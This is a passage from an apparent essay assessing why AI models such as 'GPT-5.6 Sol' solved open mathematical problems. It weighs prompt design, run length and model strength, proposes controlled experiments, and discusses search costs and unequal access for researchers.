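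Both readings can be true. The release of a stronger model would explain when the problems were solved, and the state of the literature would explain which ones were. Under the rival reading, though, the two proofs are not independent. Both use all the powers of f, and a single model trained on the same papers could easily lead two sets of users to the same idea. The proofs are better evidence that Sol could solve this problem than that any good searcher could have.

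Kerger's result also has a close counterpart. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) covers randomized algorithms, while Kerger's proof covers only deterministic ones, and it describes Kerger's work as independent and concurrent. One more such pair is not enough to settle whether the prompt and the long run made the difference.

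Lorist and Schwenninger produced the second proof without the long prompt or the long run, which is mainly why it matters for assessing Jin's method. Together with Dobriban's result, their proof makes readiness plus a strong new model the best supported of the three explanations. The safeguards may still have been necessary for Jin, who could not steer the model as the two experts could.

### The experiment Wick proposes

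Wick suggests taking a real research problem and running the search in four versions:

- Jin's strategy, essentially unchanged
- the same strategy without the assumption that the conjecture is true
- a version in which an expert in the field chooses the approach families
- a version that spends a substantial part of its effort on counterexamples and on destroying proposed lemmas

At first, he would count new lemmas, reformulations, counterexamples to plausible ideas, and connections an expert had not seen, as well as complete solutions. This is sensible because complete proofs are rare, and pass-or-fail scoring would ignore most of what a run produces. He would also do small exploratory runs on several candidate problems before using much compute.

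Some of these versions already have rough counterparts. Kerger's prompt left the answer open and included approaches chosen by an expert, and Dobriban asked for a proof or a disproof. But they worked on different problems, so their results aren't comparable with Jin's.

Wick's design would show which parts of the prompt are worth keeping. It would not decide between the three explanations, because all four versions are long searches with elaborate instructions. That would take at least three more tests: a one-line request with the same amount of computing, Jin's prompt with a one-hour limit, and Jin's prompt given to GPT-5.5. If the one-line request did as well as the full prompt, the safeguards were not the cause. If the one-hour runs did as well, the length of the run was not the cause. If GPT-5.5 succeeded with Jin's prompt, the new model was not essential.

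Crouzeix's conjecture would be a good test problem, provided that OpenAI keeps GPT-5.6 Sol available. Sol's training ended before the proofs appeared, so with web access turned off, the test conditions would be much as they were in July. A newer model may have been trained on the proofs. Ten runs with each of two prompts would be enough to detect a large difference. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight successes with one and two with the other would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

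Finding out whether elaborate prompts help in general would take far more. Suppose the usual success rate is 9 per cent, as in OpenAI's October release, and the better prompt doubles it. A standard calculation then calls for about 225 problems for each prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. (Giving both prompts the same problems would reduce the number somewhat.)

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind, either on Crouzeix's conjecture or on a larger set of problems. For now, the belief that long prompts help is based on reports like Kerger's, from people who changed the prompt and the model at the same time.

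### What such runs cost

Jin has not published what the session cost. Leech and colleagues estimate that the three hours behind an average October result cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars. At that hourly rate, sixteen hours with one agent would cost about 500 to 5,000 dollars, and more with several agents. This is a guess, since it applies one model's rate to another, and it is not what users pay. Kerger's project used less than a tenth of the weekly allowance on a subscription that costs 200 dollars a month, and OpenAI covered the rest of the expense.

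A hospital doctor or a lecturer can therefore afford one lucky run. The method is expensive because most attempts fail. OpenAI got 372 results from about 4,000 problems, which is nearly eleven attempts for each result. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each result cost about 1,100 to 11,000 dollars. If the rumour about the August results is right, each took 50 attempts, which at 2,000 dollars an attempt is up to 100,000 dollars. Someone who can afford only one attempt will probably fail, while a laboratory that can afford thousands can count on some successes and choose which to announce.

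This is close to the worry Wick lists first. Pure mathematics has needed little equipment, so someone at a modest university could work on the same theorem as someone at a famous one. Wick compares a well-funded group that runs searches for weeks with a student who has a few hours on a conversational model. He thinks departments should deal with access before refereeing or disclosure, because access determines who has results to referee and disclose. He worries most about graduate students and junior staff, who have the least power to negotiate for access.

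Jin and Kerger are partial counterexamples, because both used products that anybody could buy. OpenAI has also begun to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, as it announced before publishing *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. This covers the cost of a subscription, but it doesn't provide access to the unreleased models behind the August and October results, which no university could have paid to use. A mathematician who wants to know whether such a model can settle a particular conjecture has to wait for its release or hope that OpenAI chooses to try the conjecture itself.
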